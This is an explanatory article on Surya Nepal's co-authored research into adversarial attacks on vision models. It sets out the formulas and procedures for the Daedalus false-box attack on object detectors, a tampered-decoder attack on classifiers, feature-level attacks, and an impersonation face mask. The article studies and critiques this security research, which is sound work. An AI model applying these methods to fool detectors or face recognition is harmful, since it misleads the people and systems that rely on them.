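# Surya Nepal's co-authored research on adversarial examples against vision models

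## Adversarial examples, object detectors and Nepal's part in the research

Surya Nepal is a cybersecurity researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between 2018 and 2024 he co-authored papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong, often through changes a person hardly notices. The papers cover image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label; object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it; and face recognition systems. The best known paper, Daedalus, presents an attack that makes an object detector report thousands of false boxes. Several of the others propose defences.

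### The people behind the papers

According to his CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Surya Nepal*, Nepal has worked at CSIRO since 2000 and leads its Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group, which has more than 40 researchers and more than 40 students. Attacks on vision models are a small part of his work. He has more than 400 publications, and the profile's list of key papers includes a dozen recent ones on topics such as firmware testing, software vulnerabilities and backdoors in neural networks, but does not include Daedalus.

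In a 2025 talk, *The Evolution of Cybersecurity Research at CSIRO*, Nepal lists "Red Teaming and adversarial testing" under the security and safety of AI systems, next to poisoning and backdoors, though his slides do not name Daedalus. On another slide, about a quantum computing project with the Australian Army, he pairs a picture with a manipulated copy, describes AI vulnerabilities as "a big threat" and writes that better training of ordinary models "Does NOT guarantee trust". He then presents quantum machine learning as a more resilient alternative. Nepal thanks the students and staff who contributed to the research and describes himself as involved "in some capacity".

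Derui Wang, who also goes by Derek, led Daedalus. He did his doctorate jointly at Swinburne University of Technology and Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, according to CSIRO's *Our Staff*. He held a Data61 scholarship from 2017 to 2020 and is now a senior research scientist at CSIRO, according to its page *Dr Derek Wang*. The first version of Daedalus, from February 2019, had five authors. Two more joined for the version published in *IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics* in 2022, according to the *Surya Nepal* page in the online bibliography dblp. Wang also led two related papers, a defence dating from 2018 and an attack through generative models dating from 2019. Their journal versions have the same five authors as the first version of Daedalus.

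Shuo Wang led separate work from 2020 to 2022 on adversarial examples that change meaningful features of an image, and on defences that also manipulate such features. Huihui Gong led the three most recent papers, from 2023 and 2024. One presents an attack on masked-face recognition, and the other two present methods for making models more robust. Nepal is the fifth of six authors on all three. The first author of a computer science paper has usually done most of the work, but the author lists do not show what each of the others contributed.

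### The optimisation behind an adversarial example

Szegedy and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration of adversarial examples in a 2014 paper, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). They treated the image as something to optimise, and searched for the change that would most increase the model's error. Most of the attacks that followed work in a similar way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, write the general problem as

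$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot L(F(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $F$ is the model, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change the attacker adds to the image. The first term measures the size of the perturbation. The second is an adversarial loss, which falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. $y$ can be either the correct output, which the attacker wants the model to avoid, or a chosen wrong output that the attacker wants it to produce.

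The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the optimization barely changes the image and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds but the changes may be visible. Attackers therefore try several values and look for the smallest perturbation that still works.

There are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it penalises large changes to any one pixel. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that have changed, regardless of how much. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels is a list of 519,168 numbers. Shifting every number by 0.01 gives an $L_2$ norm of about 7.2, while changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives an $L_2$ norm of 1. The second change has the smaller $L_2$ norm, but a viewer may well find it easier to spot, so a small norm is an imperfect sign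 that a change is hard to notice.

The condition on the right keeps every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), since values outside that range do not form an image. Wang and colleagues meet this condition with a technique from Carlini and Wagner's well-known 2017 attack on classifiers. They optimise a new variable $\omega$ instead of the perturbation, and set each pixel of the altered image to $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(\omega_i)+1)$. The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1.

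The rest is gradient descent, the same procedure that developers use to train neural networks. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to reduce the error on a fixed set of images, whereas the attacker adjusts the image and leaves the parameters unchanged.

### What the attacker knows

Computing those gradients requires access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for the cases in between. It also distinguishes these attacks, which alter the input to a trained model,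 from poisoning, which tampers with training.

Few real attackers would have white-box access, and black-box attacks are more practical. NIST argues for studying white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst-case adversary and show whether a defence holds up.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. An attacker can therefore run the white-box optimisation on their own model and try the result on the target. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* presents this transfer as a sign that adversarial examples exploit something basic about the data or the learning process, not just the quirks of one model's parameters.

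Wang and colleagues expected their adversarial examples to transfer poorly between object detectors with different backbones (the backbone is the large network that extracts features from the image), because the features differ so much. They still thought black-box attacks feasible, because developers reuse the same few models. They gathered 1,696 object detection projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 1,561 of them, or 92%, used one of seven detectors. Many also loaded the same published parameters. An attacker who correctly guesses the detector and parameters is in effect carrying out a white-box attack. The count is only a rough guide, because they assigned each project to the detector its readme file mentioned most often, and public code on GitHub may not resemble what companies deploy.

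### Inside an object detector

An object detector gives an attacker more to target than a classifier that outputs a single label. The detector proposes thousands of boxes and then discards nearly all of them, and an attack can interfere with either step.

Daedalus mainly targeted YOLO-v3, which Redmon and Farhadi (2018) introduced in *YOLOv3* as a modest update to their earlier detectors. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", finds all the objects in an image in a single pass. YOLO-v3 was the latest version when Wang and colleagues attacked it, but the family had reached its tenth version by the time of the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024).

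With an input of 416 by 416 pixels, YOLO-v3 divides the image into three grids, with 13, 26 and 52 cells a side. A cell in the coarsest grid covers 32 by 32 pixels and helps with large objects; a cell in the finest covers 8 by 8. Every cell proposes three boxes, whatever the picture contains, so the number of candidates never changes:

$$3 \times (13^2 + 26^2 + 52^2) = 3 \times 3{,}549 = 10{,}647$$

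When trained on COCO, a Microsoft collection of photographs with 80 labelled object categories, the network outputs 85 numbers for each box. Four give the box's position and size, one is an "objectness" score for whether it contains an object, and 80 are category probabilities.

The way the network sets the size matters for what follows. It starts from an anchor box, a typical shape that Redmon and Farhadi found by clustering the boxes in the training data, and then stretches or shrinks it. If the anchor has width $p_w$ and the network outputs $t_w$, the final width is

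$$b_w = p_w e^{t_w}$$

An output of 0 leaves the anchor's width unchanged, and an output of −2 cuts it to about 14% of the original. The height follows the same rule. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, keeps the centre of the box inside its cell. All of these operations are differentiable, so someone who knows the parameters can compute how a change to any pixel would alter the size, position and score of any box.

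The detector then computes a confidence for each box by multiplying its objectness by its highest category probability. For example, an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "dog" give a confidence of 0.72. The detector discards boxes that score too low; Wang and colleagues used the recommended objectness threshold of 0.5. The remaining boxes still include many duplicates, because several neighbouring cells tend to detect the same object.

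### Non-maximum suppression

Removing the duplicates is the job of non-maximum suppression (NMS), a filtering step that keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. Terven and Cordova-Esparza (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, set out the procedure, which Wang and colleagues apply to each object category separately:

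1. Sort the remaining boxes by confidence, from high to low.
2. Move the most confident box to the list of final detections.
3. Compute the IoU between that box and every box still waiting.
4. Delete each waiting box whose IoU exceeds a set threshold.
5. Go back to step 2 with whatever is left, and stop when nothing is.

Suppose two boxes for the same dog each measure 100 by 100 pixels, and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other. They overlap by 80 by 100 pixels, or 8,000 pixels, and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels. The IoU is therefore 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the box with the lower confidence score.

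At a shift of 40 pixels, the IoU would be 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43, and the detector would keep both boxes. That is correct if the picture shows two dogs side by side, but if it shows only one, the second box is a duplicate. Raising the threshold keeps more boxes around neighbouring objects but also keeps more duplicates, so no setting is correct for every picture.

NMS is a fixed rule, not a learned one, and versions of it have been used in object detection for around 50 years. It uses only the coordinates and scores from the network, without access to the image. If the two boxes are still shifted by 20 pixels but shrink to 10 by 10, they no longer touch and their IoU is 0, so NMS keeps both even if they came from the same dog. Daedalus exploits this inability to recognise small, separate boxes as duplicates.

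### Two measures of damage

Wang and colleagues report the effect of their attack mainly through two numbers. The false positive rate, in their usage, is the share of all reported boxes that are wrong:

$$\text{FP rate} = \frac{\text{false boxes}}{\text{all reported boxes}}$$

Here the term means one minus precision, where precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. A box is correct if it has the right category and overlaps the true box by more than a chosen IoU. Leftover duplicates count as false. Statisticians usually use the term for the share of actual negatives that a test wrongly flags.

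The other number is mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for object detectors. It combines precision with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. For each category, the evaluator lowers the confidence threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. The mAP is the mean of those areas over all categories.

Terven and Cordova-Esparza explain that the calculation varies by benchmark. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark samples the curve at 11 points. COCO samples it at 101 and averages the results over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. The threshold greatly affects the score. Redmon and Farhadi report that YOLO-v3 scores 57.9 at an IoU of 0.5, 34.4 at 0.75, and 33.0 on the COCO average. Wang and colleagues give separate scores at 0.5 and 0.75, so their figures are not comparable with COCO averages.

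Redmon and Farhadi criticized mAP because it depends only on how a detector ranks its boxes within each category, so a detector can score perfectly while covering an image in spurious detections. This affects how to interpret an attack like Daedalus. If a detector finds all ten dogs in a test and also reports 990 false ones, its false positive rate is 99% however the boxes are ranked. If the ten correct boxes have the highest confidence, precision stays at 100% up to full recall, and the mAP is 100%. If all 990 false boxes rank above the correct ones, neither precision nor mAP rises above 1%. An attacker who wants to bring mAP down to zero therefore needs false boxes with high confidence, not just a large number of them.

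## How Daedalus floods a detector with false boxes

Daedalus alters a photograph so that each box the detector proposes shrinks around its centre. The boxes no longer overlap, so their intersection over union (IoU) falls to zero and non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes only overlapping boxes, keeps them all.

Besides shrinking the boxes, the attack has to raise their confidence, because YOLO-v3 throws out low-scoring boxes before NMS starts. Most of its 10,647 candidates score low on a normal picture, since most of the picture is background.

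The attack does not need NMS to be differentiable, because it changes the boxes before they reach NMS. The changes to the output can be modest, since lowering a box's width and height outputs by 2.3 each reduces both dimensions to about a tenth of their original size and the area to about 1%.

Earlier attacks on object detectors mostly tried to make them misname objects. Wang and colleagues instead wanted to create a maze of false detections, so they named their attack Daedalus, after the builder of the Labyrinth in Greek myth.

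### Three candidate losses

Daedalus has three versions of its adversarial loss, which differ in how they keep the boxes apart. All three include the squared difference between each box's confidence and 1, so minimising the loss pushes the boxes towards full confidence.

The IoU loss adds the average IoU between each box and the others in its category. This is the quantity NMS checks, but computing it means comparing every pair of boxes. If all 10,647 boxes belonged to one category, there would be about 57 million pairs. The distance loss replaces IoU with two simpler terms, one for the area of each box and one that grows as the centres of two boxes get closer. It still compares pairs. The size loss drops the distances and keeps only the area:

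$$f_3 = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\;\underset{i:\,\arg\max(p_i)=\lambda}{\mathbb{E}}\left[\left(b_i^0 \cdot \max(p_i) - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{b_i^w\, b_i^h}{W \times H}\right)^2\right]$$

$\Lambda$ is the set of object categories the attacker has chosen, and the expectation is an average over all boxes whose most likely category is $\lambda$. Inside the brackets, $b_i^0$ is the objectness of box $i$ and $\max(p_i)$ is its highest category probability, so their product is the confidence. The second term is the square of the ratio of the box's area to the image's area. An attacker can put all 80 COCO categories in $\Lambda$ or only one. Wang and colleagues mostly attacked all 80, but also showed examples that target only people or only cars.

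In an image of 416 by 416 pixels, a box of 100 by 100 pixels with a confidence of 0.05 has a confidence term of $(0.05 - 1)^2$, or about 0.90, and an area term of $(10{,}000 / 173{,}056)^2$, or about 0.003. For a box like this, the optimisation can reduce the loss far more by raising the confidence than by shrinking the box. Only very large boxes have a substantial area term.

The size loss is also only an indirect way to reduce overlap. Each grid cell proposes three boxes, and any two with the same centre overlap however small they are. If an 8 by 8 box is centred inside a 10 by 10 box, their IoU is 0.64, so NMS at a threshold of 0.5 would still delete one of them, but the attack doesn't need every box to survive.

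### Searching for a small perturbation

The attacker sets the strength of the attack with the attack confidence, $\gamma$, which is separate from the confidence score of a box. The attack succeeds only if the loss falls by at least the fraction $\gamma$. If the loss on the original image is 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.3, the loss on the altered image must be 0.63 or less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it must be 0.09 or less.

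The attack also has to find a good value for $c$, the constant that weighs the adversarial loss against the size of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues do this by binary search:

1. Start with $c$ at 10 and run gradient descent on the image for a fixed number of iterations.
2. Take the best altered image and check whether its loss has fallen far enough.
3. If it has, make this $c$ the new upper limit. If it has not, make it the new lower limit.
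4. Set $c$ halfway between the two limits and run gradient descent again.

Suppose the lower limit starts at 0. If the attack succeeds at 10, the next attempt uses 5, which gives more weight to keeping the perturbation small. If that fails, the next uses 7.5. The search runs for at most five steps, so it is coarse, and a smaller perturbation may well have existed for some images.

This procedure is the $L_2$ version of the attack, and it can change every pixel a little. The $L_0$ version aims to change fewer pixels. The number of changed pixels is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Instead, at each iteration the $L_0$ version sets all but the largest gradients to zero, so that only the pixels with those gradients change.

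### Why the size loss won

To choose among the losses, Wang and colleagues ran the $L_2$ attack with each one on ten random COCO images, using one graphics processor per image. The attack took an average of 1,337 seconds (about 22 minutes) per image with the size loss, 1,549 seconds with the distance loss and 2,376 seconds with the IoU loss.

All three losses succeeded on every image at low $\gamma$, but the size loss worked best as $\gamma$ rose. At the highest $\gamma$ in the comparison, the size loss succeeded on four of the ten images, the distance loss on two, and the IoU loss on none.

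The size loss is clearly faster, but the success rates are harder to interpret. Each loss had to fall by the same fraction of its starting value, but the losses contain different terms, so the same fraction can mean different amounts of damage to the detector. The comparison covers running time, processor use and success in lowering the loss, but not how many false boxes each loss produced. It supports the size loss as an effective choice that needs little computation, but gives less evidence about whether the other two would do more damage when they succeed.

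Even the fastest version of Daedalus is far too slow to alter a live video frame by frame. An attacker would have to prepare an image in advance or find one perturbation that works in many scenes.

### Results on YOLO-v3

For the main tests, Wang and colleagues attacked images from COCO's 2017 validation set, ten at each value of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and another 100 at $\gamma$ of 0.3 and 0.7. They then ran NMS on the results at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

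Even at a $\gamma$ of 0.1, at least 90% of the reported boxes were false at every NMS threshold tested. At high $\gamma$, the false positive rate reached 99.9%. Changing the threshold made little difference to the stronger attacks. A threshold stricter than those tested would not help against boxes that do not touch.

The Daedalus paper's formula for the false positive rate adds 1 to both the number of false boxes and the total, to avoid dividing by zero when the detector finds nothing. A clean image with eight correct boxes and no false ones therefore has a rate of 1/9, or 11%, and an image with no boxes has a rate of 100%. The adjustment makes little difference when there are thousands of boxes.

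On 100 clean images, YOLO-v3 reported 812 boxes, or about eight per image. After the Daedalus attack, it reported 286,469 boxes on the same images, or about 2,865 per image. That is 353 times as many, and equivalent to 27% of all the candidates the network proposes. Even if all 812 original detections had been correct and had survived the attack, 99.7% of the boxes would have been false.

The attack also reduced mAP from 45–59% to 0–17.8%, and to 0 once $\gamma$ passed 0.2. Daedalus removes correct detections as well as adding false ones, because its loss applies to every box in the chosen categories, including the correct ones. If the box around a dog shrinks from 100 by 100 pixels to 10 by 10, its IoU with the true box is at most 0.01, far below the 0.5 it needs to count as correct. Extra boxes alone would not guarantee this drop in mAP.

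Ten images per setting is a small sample for a score averaged over object categories, so the exact figures at each $\gamma$ deserve little weight. The attack often failed at high $\gamma$ in the comparison of losses, so the results there may also come from images that were easier to attack. Still, the collapse in the score is too large to be explained by sampling error.

### Soft-NMS and another detector

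The Soft-NMS variant lowers the confidence of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. The linear version multiplies the score of a box that overlaps too much by 1 minus the IoU, while the Gaussian version reduces the score along a bell-shaped curve. Both leave a box's score unchanged when the IoU is zero, so neither can suppress boxes that no longer overlap.

Wang and colleagues tested both the ordinary filter and the gentler one on YOLO-v3, and the gentler one was no safer. The $L_0$ examples produced a false positive rate of 100% at every $\gamma$, and the $L_2$ examples did so once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.2.

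They also attacked RetinaNet, a detector with a different backbone, by computing the same size loss from its boxes. They made ten $L_2$ examples at a $\gamma$ of 0.3, which raised the false positive rate to 99% and cut mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from about 27% to below 5%. The weakness is therefore not limited to YOLO-v3. This was still a white-box attack, because they optimised the images on RetinaNet itself.

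### How visible the changes are

Wang and colleagues describe the perturbation as "imperceptible". They support this with example images and a table of $L_2$ distortions for both versions of the attack. For the $L_2$ version, the average distortion rises from about 131 at a $\gamma$ of 0.1 to 14,391 at 0.9.

Those numbers do not fit the paper's definitions. The paper scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, so none of the 519,168 values in a 416 by 416 colour image can change by more than 1, and the $L_2$ norm cannot exceed $\sqrt{519{,}168}$, or about 720. The average for the $L_2$ attack is above that limit at every $\gamma$ from 0.6 upwards. The table must use another scale, which the paper does not state.

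The distortions may be on the 0-to-255 pixel scale usual in image files, or they may be sums of squared changes on the 0-to-1 scale, without the final square root. These two readings imply very different visible changes to the image. The last two columns below convert the averages for the $L_2$ attack into a typical (root-mean-square) change per colour value, in steps out of 255.

| $\gamma$ | Average distortion, $L_0$ attack | Average distortion, $L_2$ attack | Typical change if pixels run from 0 to 255 | Typical change if the square root is missing |
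|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88 | 131 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 440 | 97 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 736 | 345 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 1,992 | 1,835 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | none found | 14,391 | 20 | 42 |

A typical change of four steps or fewer would be hard to notice in most photographs, so the claim is believable at low $\gamma$ on either reading. It is not believable at 0.9, where a change of 20 steps would probably show as noise and one of 42 would be obvious. The 99.9% false positive rate comes from the stronger attacks, so it should not be paired with the smallest distortions. However, the attack also does serious harm at lower settings. At a $\gamma$ of 0.3, mAP had already fallen to 0, and the $L_2$ attack had its lowest average distortion.

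The averages do not rise smoothly as $\gamma$ increases. For the $L_2$ attack, the average at a $\gamma$ of 0.2 is 219, more than twice the average at 0.3. For the $L_0$ attack, it rises to 12,766 at 0.6 and falls to 1,992 at 0.7. Such swings are unsurprising with ten images per setting and a five-step search for $c$.

Trying to change fewer pixels did not generally make the attack less conspicuous. At settings from 0.2 to 0.7, the $L_2$ version had lower average distortion than the $L_0$ version. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because each grid cell produces detections for its own part of the image. Cells that the perturbation leaves alone still produce normal detections, which NMS can filter, so the $L_0$ version has to alter most of the pixels. The $L_0$ version did better at 0.8, with an average distortion of 1,502 against 9,954 for $L_2$, but it found no examples at 0.9.

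### One image against three detectors

All the attacks described so far require the target's parameters. To attack a detector without them, Wang and colleagues proposed making one image that works on several popular detectors, in the hope that the unknown target is one of them, so the method does not rely on transfer to an unfamiliar model. They make the image by minimising the average of the detectors' losses.

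The researchers made the adversarial images using YOLO-v3, SSD and RetinaNet together. These detectors have three different backbones, and limited GPU memory kept the researchers from adding more. The images caused dense false detections on all three, which is significant because a single perturbation had to work on three quite different networks. But the paper shows results only on the detectors used to make the images. A black-box test would hold one detector back, for instance by making the images on YOLO-v3 and SSD and trying them on RetinaNet.

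Wang and colleagues base their case for a wider threat on a census of 1,696 GitHub projects. SSD was the most common detector, with 605 projects, while YOLO-v3 had 251 and RetinaNet 75. They state that an adversarial example made for all three "can already break 54.9%" of the projects. However, they did not attack those projects, and the figure is the share that appear to use the same families of detector. Two SSD projects can still differ in backbone, training data and parameters. The attack should carry over to projects that load exactly the parameters the attacker used, but it is unknown how many of the 931 projects using these detectors do so.

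The paper's conclusion is more cautious, and concedes that it is difficult to make universal examples for attacks with no knowledge of the target.

### Printed patterns

To change the pixels of a digital image, an attacker needs access to the file or the camera's feed. A printed pattern would remove that need, but it has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and despite the printer's imperfect colours. Wang and colleagues suggested combining Daedalus with Expectation over Transformation, a technique that optimises an image over many random changes, such as rotations and shifts in brightness, so that the result does not depend on one exact view.

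Wang's GitHub account, NeuralSec, hosts the code for the digital attack and a separate repository for making physical examples. Unlike a digital perturbation, a printed pattern does not have to be imperceptible, because people can see it without recognising it as an attack.

The paper names autonomous vehicles among the systems at risk. Its measurements on altered digital images provide no evidence that a printed pattern at the roadside would work on a car, which has to detect objects tens of metres ahead, outdoors and from a changing angle.

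## Attacks through generative models and on face recognition

Daedalus runs a new optimisation for every image and writes the result directly to the pixels. Nepal also co-authored three attacks that introduce the change elsewhere: in a generative model that images pass through before reaching a classifier, in a code that describes features such as a smile, and in the pattern on a face mask. They target image classifiers and face recognition systems.

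### A malicious decoder in the middle

In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone secretly intercepts and alters the traffic between two parties. *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a camera and the classifier that labels its pictures. The attacker sees a stream of new images and has no time to run a long search on each one.

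Their solution uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent code. It outputs a mean and a variance for each number, then draws the code at random from those distributions. The decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Wang and colleagues used codes of 10 numbers for MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and 128 numbers for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

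Ordinary training penalises poor reconstructions, and also penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. Because of the second penalty, different encoders produce broadly similar codes, so an attacker has some chance of replacing one decoder with another. The attacker prepares the replacement in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder.
2. If the target system has its own encoder with unknown parameters, collect the codes it produces for known images, and train the decoder to turn those codes back into the images.
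3. Freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder to mislead the classifier.

The last stage minimises

$$c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\Big) + \|g_\theta(e(x)) - x\|_2$$

Here $e$ is the encoder, $g_\theta$ is the decoder with parameters $\theta$, and $Z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for category $i$ on the decoder's output. The first term falls as the score of the attacker's chosen category, $t$, rises relative to the highest score among the other categories, and stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$. The second term keeps the output close to the original image. Per-image attacks make the same trade-off, but here the optimisation adjusts the decoder over a whole dataset, so that afterwards each new image needs only one pass through the networks.

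Wang and colleagues compared the decoder with three other attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for a small perturbation over many steps, and advGAN also trains a generative model in advance.

| Attack | Seconds per image, MNIST | Seconds per image, CIFAR10 | Average $L_2$ distortion, MNIST | Average $L_2$ distortion, CIFAR10 |
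|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious decoder | 0.0002 | 0.00035 | 3.9–4.0 | 4.8 |
| advGAN | 0.00185 | 0.0105 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| FGSM | 1.88 | 1.97 | 7.5 | 16.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 77.5 | 57.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The decoder was about 390,000 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST and 160,000 times as fast on CIFAR10. Those figures exclude training, but if training took an hour, the decoder would take less time overall after 47 MNIST images. The gap with FGSM is harder to believe, because a single gradient step on networks this small should not take nearly two seconds. The software probably accounts for most of that time.

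The decoder is fast, but it changes images more than Carlini and Wagner's attack does. Its average distortion was about four times as large on MNIST and 30 times as large on CIFAR10, where its images were visibly blurry. Wang and colleagues attribute the blur to the autoencoder, which loses detail even without an attack, and suggest using a better generative model.

They measured success on 1,000 test images from each collection, using only images that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after a pass through an honest autoencoder, so any error was due to the attack. They trained ten decoders per collection, one for each category the attacker might want. When the attacker knew the classifier's parameters, the decoders succeeded on average on about 98% of digits and more than 99% of photographs. In the black-box tests, they trained the decoders against a substitute classifier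 and relied on the attack transferring to the target, and the averages fell to 38% and 59%. These results varied by category, from 18% to 62% for digits and from 31% to 90% for photographs. The abstract's success rate of "above 95%" therefore doesn't hold for targeted attacks on an unknown classifier.

Hiding the encoder as well made almost no difference, with averages of 38% and 58%. But under the paper's definition of this hardest setting, the attacker may not query the encoder to learn about the codes, and the second stage of the preparation involves such queries.

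In black-box tests where any wrong label counted as a success, the decoder beat both advGAN and Carlini and Wagner's attack. However, Wang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack at its lowest confidence setting, and they acknowledge that a higher setting might make it more successful.

The attacker also has to install the decoder where it can alter the user's pictures. The paper's example is a tampered software library for a cloud image-labelling service. The library would alter pictures on the user's own computer before encrypting and sending them. Wang and colleagues argue that this would be harder to detect than simply inventing the labels, which an attacker with that much control could also do. Altered pictures still go to the real server and bring back real replies, while invented labels would be exposed by the missing network traffic. They described this scenario but did not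 build it.

### Changing features instead of pixels

*Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) changes the latent code itself, whereas the malicious decoder changes how the system turns that code back into an image. Shuo Wang led the work, and Nepal is the fourth of six authors. They wanted changes that mean something to a person, such as a thicker pen stroke or a broader smile, which can alter many pixels and still look natural. A revised version, *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation in Latent Space*, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2023.

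In an ordinary autoencoder, changing one number in the code may alter a digit's thickness, slant and shape at once. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to produce a disentangled code, in which each number controls one feature. They added a penalty for statistical dependence between the numbers, and another for codes from which a separate classifier could predict the digit. The second penalty pushes the code towards features that all digits share, such as stroke thickness. For digits, the code has 20 numbers, and the team picked out 11 with a recognisable meaning, such as thickness, rotation or width.

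For faces, the team trained two linked autoencoders that translate between, for example, neutral and smiling faces. Faces needed a much longer code, made up of 256 grids of 64 by 64 numbers, or more than a million numbers. Four of the grids corresponded to lighting, smile, beard and age.

The attack looks for the smallest change $\Delta z$ to one feature that meets two conditions:

$$F(D(z + \Delta z)) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \text{similarity}\big(D(z+\Delta z),\, x\big) \geq \theta$$

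$F$ is the classifier, $D$ is the decoder, $z$ is the code of the original image $x$, and $y$ is its correct label. The attack tries random changes, starting with small ones and gradually widening the range. The attacker needs the classifier's training data or similar images, but not its parameters, because the attack needs no gradients.

Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was 99.1% accurate and a network that identified celebrities with 81.3% accuracy. They report success rates above 80% when the attack could change only one particular feature, and up to 100% when it could use any feature. A comparison attack that changed the whole code at random had a success rate of 0%.

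The criterion for success explains much of this contrast. An image counted as a success only if at least 10% of the random changes in a given range fooled the classifier, although a real attacker needs only one that does. The comparison attack searches for the smallest change that works, so it may find one even where few similar changes would fool the classifier.

The evidence that the images look natural is weak, especially for faces. The team measured structural similarity (SSIM), a score based on brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 100%. The best version of the attack averaged 84% on digits but only 32% on faces. That is better than the comparison attack's 17%, but well below the paper's default threshold of 52%. A real smile would also lower the score, so a low score does not prove that a face looks wrong. The team did not ask people to judge the images.

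In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) recruited 346 participants to rate how modified real and altered photographs looked. They tested six attacks of this general kind, none of which limits the change to each pixel. Three alter colours and three use diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. All six failed the test for looking unmodified. They did not test Shuo Wang's attack, but they cite evidence that automated similarity scores predict human perception poorly.

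Their definition of a successful attack also requires that people still give the image its original label. Some of the altered digits may not meet that condition. The 2020 paper describes changing the thickness of a 7 until the classifier labels it a 1, and refers to digits that "fool both a classifier and human". If a person also sees a 1, the classifier has arguably made no mistake.

An attack that appears to work by changing a visible feature, such as a smile, may also rely partly on hidden noise. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found this in DiffPrivate, a recent attack that edits faces with a diffusion model. DiffPrivate became much less effective after JPEG compression, which disturbs fine pixel detail but leaves a smile or beard in place. Shuo Wang and colleagues report no JPEG compression test.

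Later work nevertheless supports the basic idea. Shapira and colleagues built an attack that changes only the latent code of a face generator. They found no clear sign of hidden noise in the resulting images, yet the attack fooled face recognition models at a high rate. They also developed a defence that trains the model on altered faces, and knew of no established defence against such attacks on face recognition before it. Their defence raised accuracy by up to 28.6% under their own attack and by up to 46.3% under DiffPrivate, an attack they had not used in training.

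### A face mask that impersonates someone

A face recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding, and matches two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. An attacker may want to avoid being recognised (dodging) or to be mistaken for a particular person (impersonation). Gong, Dong and colleagues (2023) attempted impersonation, the harder of the two, in *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization*.

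The attacker controls only the pattern on a face mask. A neural network generates it by style transfer, redrawing a basic pattern in the style of another picture. Gong and colleagues began with a network that produces harmless decorative masks and retrained it to minimise

$$L_{\text{identity}} + w_1 L_{\text{change}} + w_2 L_{\text{roughness}} + w_3 L_{\text{pattern}} + w_4 L_{\text{style}}$$

The identity term falls as the embedding of the masked face approaches that of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The other four terms keep the mask close to the harmless version, smooth out differences between neighbouring pixels, and preserve the basic pattern and the chosen style. The constants $w_1$ to $w_4$ set their relative importance.

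Some styles work better than others for a given target. Picking one from a list is not differentiable, so the training uses a weighted blend of styles, adjusts the weights along with the generator, and keeps the style with the largest weight at the end. The training also fits the mask to a 3D model of each face and applies random rotations, noise and shifts in viewpoint, much like the technique that Derui Wang's team suggested for printed Daedalus patterns.

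In the white-box digital tests, Gong and colleagues trained on 400 face images and tested on 1,000 others. For four targets, the masks succeeded on 84% to 99% of faces, compared with 79% to 99% for AdvMask, an earlier adversarial mask. Bare faces matched the target less than 1% of the time. The gap between the masks was wider across 50 targets, where the new masks averaged 90% and AdvMask averaged 70%.

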